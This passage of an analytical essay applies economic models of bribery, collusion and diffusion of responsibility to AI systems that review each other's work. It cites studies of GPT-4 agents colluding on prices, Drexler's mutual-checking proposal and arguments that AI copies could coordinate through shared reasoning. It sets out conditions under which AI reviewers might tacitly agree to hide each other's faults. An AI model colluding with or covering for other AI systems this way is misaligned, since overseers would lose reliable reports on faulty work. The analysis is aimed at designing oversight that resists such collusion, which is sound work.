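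The supervisor in Tirole's model dislikes risk, so he wants extra pay to accept an occasional reward instead of a steady fee. The threat of bribery therefore costs the principal money even if nobody pays a bribe. It costs her less if bribes are hard to pay. If the roofer has to disguise the payment, and only 60 cents of each dollar is of use to the assessor, a reward of $1,200 is enough.

The same approach could work for an AI critic if its training reward exceeded anything the delegate could offer it. But as with paid searchers, a large reward for evidence also encourages convincing fakes.

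### Collusion without a contract

Two AI systems may have no money to exchange, but if each regularly reviews the other's work, they can trade silence. Suppose each gets 3 points per round while both overlook the other's faults. A system that exposes the other gets 5 points in that round, but the arrangement then breaks down and each gets 1 point per round from then on. Let d be the weight a system gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping quiet is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). Exposing the other is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Silence is at least as good if

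3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which gives d ≥ ½.

So collusion can hold without a contract if both systems give the next round at least half the weight of the present one (d ≥ 0.5). The principal can make collusion harder by increasing the reward for exposing a fault. If the reward is 9 points instead of 5, d must be at least 0.75. She can also hide who exposed the fault. If the other system takes an extra round to find out, the one that exposed it collects 5 points in both rounds, and d must be at least 0.71. If the two systems meet only once, this kind of collusion fails.

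Meeting the threshold makes collusion possible but not certain, because exposing each other in every round is also an equilibrium. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models settle on the collusive outcome when they set prices. GPT-4 agents ran competing firms over many rounds. They could see past prices and keep notes, but they couldn't communicate. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude.

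Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival sells more. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. The experiment shows that language models can reach a collusive outcome without exchanging messages, but these models were acting as sellers told to maximize profit, so we can't conclude that AI reviewers would hide each other's faults.

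### Would diverse systems manage to collude?

Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people could safely use very capable AI systems by having them check one another. Drexler considers collusion fragile when the systems differ in their knowledge and goals, gain by exposing deception, can't communicate privately and don't expect to meet again. People who design the checking process can create many of these conditions.

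Adding reviewers can also help. Suppose a faulty plan gets through only if every reviewer keeps quiet, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so. If the reviewers decide independently, the plan gets through 33 percent of the time with five reviewers and 11 percent of the time with ten. But if they are so alike that they all make the same choice, it gets through 80 percent of the time however many reviewers there are. Drexler's argument therefore depends on how different the systems are. The findings on shared mistakes suggest that systems from different companies can be less diverse than they appear, although systems that make the same mistakes aren't necessarily willing to collude.

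Sufficiently capable systems might not need the usual conditions for collusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing AI systems against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. They could then predict who would cooperate without having dealt with each other before.

Two copies of one system might collude even if they face the choice above only once and can't exchange messages. If each copy recognizes that the other will reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that the only possible outcomes are silence from both, worth 3 points each, and exposure by both, worth 1 each. It then stays silent, even though exposing a silent partner is worth 5. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*. Under standard game theory, this reasoning is mistaken, because one player's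 choice doesn't cause the other's. But a designer who relies on rivalry between copies needs to know how the copies actually reason, whichever theory is right.

In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the critic readily attacked a solver that had started as a copy of the same model, so being copies isn't enough to keep rivals from criticizing each other. The two had different roles and opposed rewards, so the reasoning that led one to defend a solution didn't lead the other to do so. There is more reason to worry about copies that have the same role and the same stake in the result.

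### When the principal gains from a coalition

Collusion between rivals can help the principal. Martimort and Semenov (2008), in *The Informational Effects of Competition and Collusion in Legislative Politics*, compared lobbies that compete with lobbies that form a coalition. Each lobby privately knows which policy it wants. The legislature wants the average of the two, adjusted by a fixed amount for the rest of society, and it commits in advance to how it will respond to the lobbies' reports. Under these conditions, competition is better for the legislature only when the lobbies' interests are far enough from its own; otherwise, a coalition whose members can credibly share information is better.

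Two ways for a legislature to set a safety standard illustrate the tradeoff. The standard can range from 0 to 100 in strictness, and each of two industries has an ideal level, with every level equally likely. The legislature wants the average of their ideals plus an extra margin for the public. If the industries form a coalition and propose the average, the legislature can accept it, but the standard is always too lax by that margin. If they compete, the legislature can adopt the stricter of the two levels they ask for. Neither has a reason to lie, because the stricter industry gets what it wants and the laxer one could only make the standard stricter by lying.

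| Extra margin the legislature wants | Average squared error, coalition | Average squared error, competition | Average squared error, ignoring both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 275 | 417 |
| 12.5 | 156 | 156 | 417 |
| 20 | 400 | 150 | 417 |

The coalition's proposal uses what both industries know but includes all of their shared bias. Competition moves the rule in the direction the legislature wants, but it uses only one industry's figure. With a small margin, the bias does less harm than losing the other figure, so the legislature prefers the coalition. (Martimort and Semenov's best rules are more refined than these two.)

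Martimort and Semenov also found that a *weak* coalition, whose members can't trust what the others tell them, is always inefficient. The members have to give each other incentives to be honest, which makes the coalition act as if its interests were further from the legislature's than they are. So a principal who wants AI systems to pool what they know should let them show each other their evidence, as long as their aims are already close to hers.

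### Silence without any agreement

Rivals can also fail to report a problem because each leaves it to the others. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*.

A game called the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, shows how this can happen among agents who all want the problem fixed. Suppose every agent gains 5 points if anyone reports a fault, but reporting costs the one who does it 1 point. An agent working alone always reports. In a team of n identical agents, each would rather let another do it, so in the symmetric equilibrium each stays silent with some probability q. An agent is indifferent between reporting and staying silent when the chance that all the others stay silent is 1 in 5, so

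qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2.

| Agents who see the fault | Chance that a given agent stays silent | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Adding reviewers therefore makes the fault more likely to go unreported, even though none of them is biased, mistaken or bribed. This result doesn't prove that language models make this trade-off.

In the volunteer's dilemma, it helps to give one agent the job of reporting. If everyone expects a particular agent to report faults, the others stay silent, and that agent is better off reporting because nobody else will. A manager with five AI reviewers may therefore gain more from making one of them responsible for raising objections than from adding a sixth.
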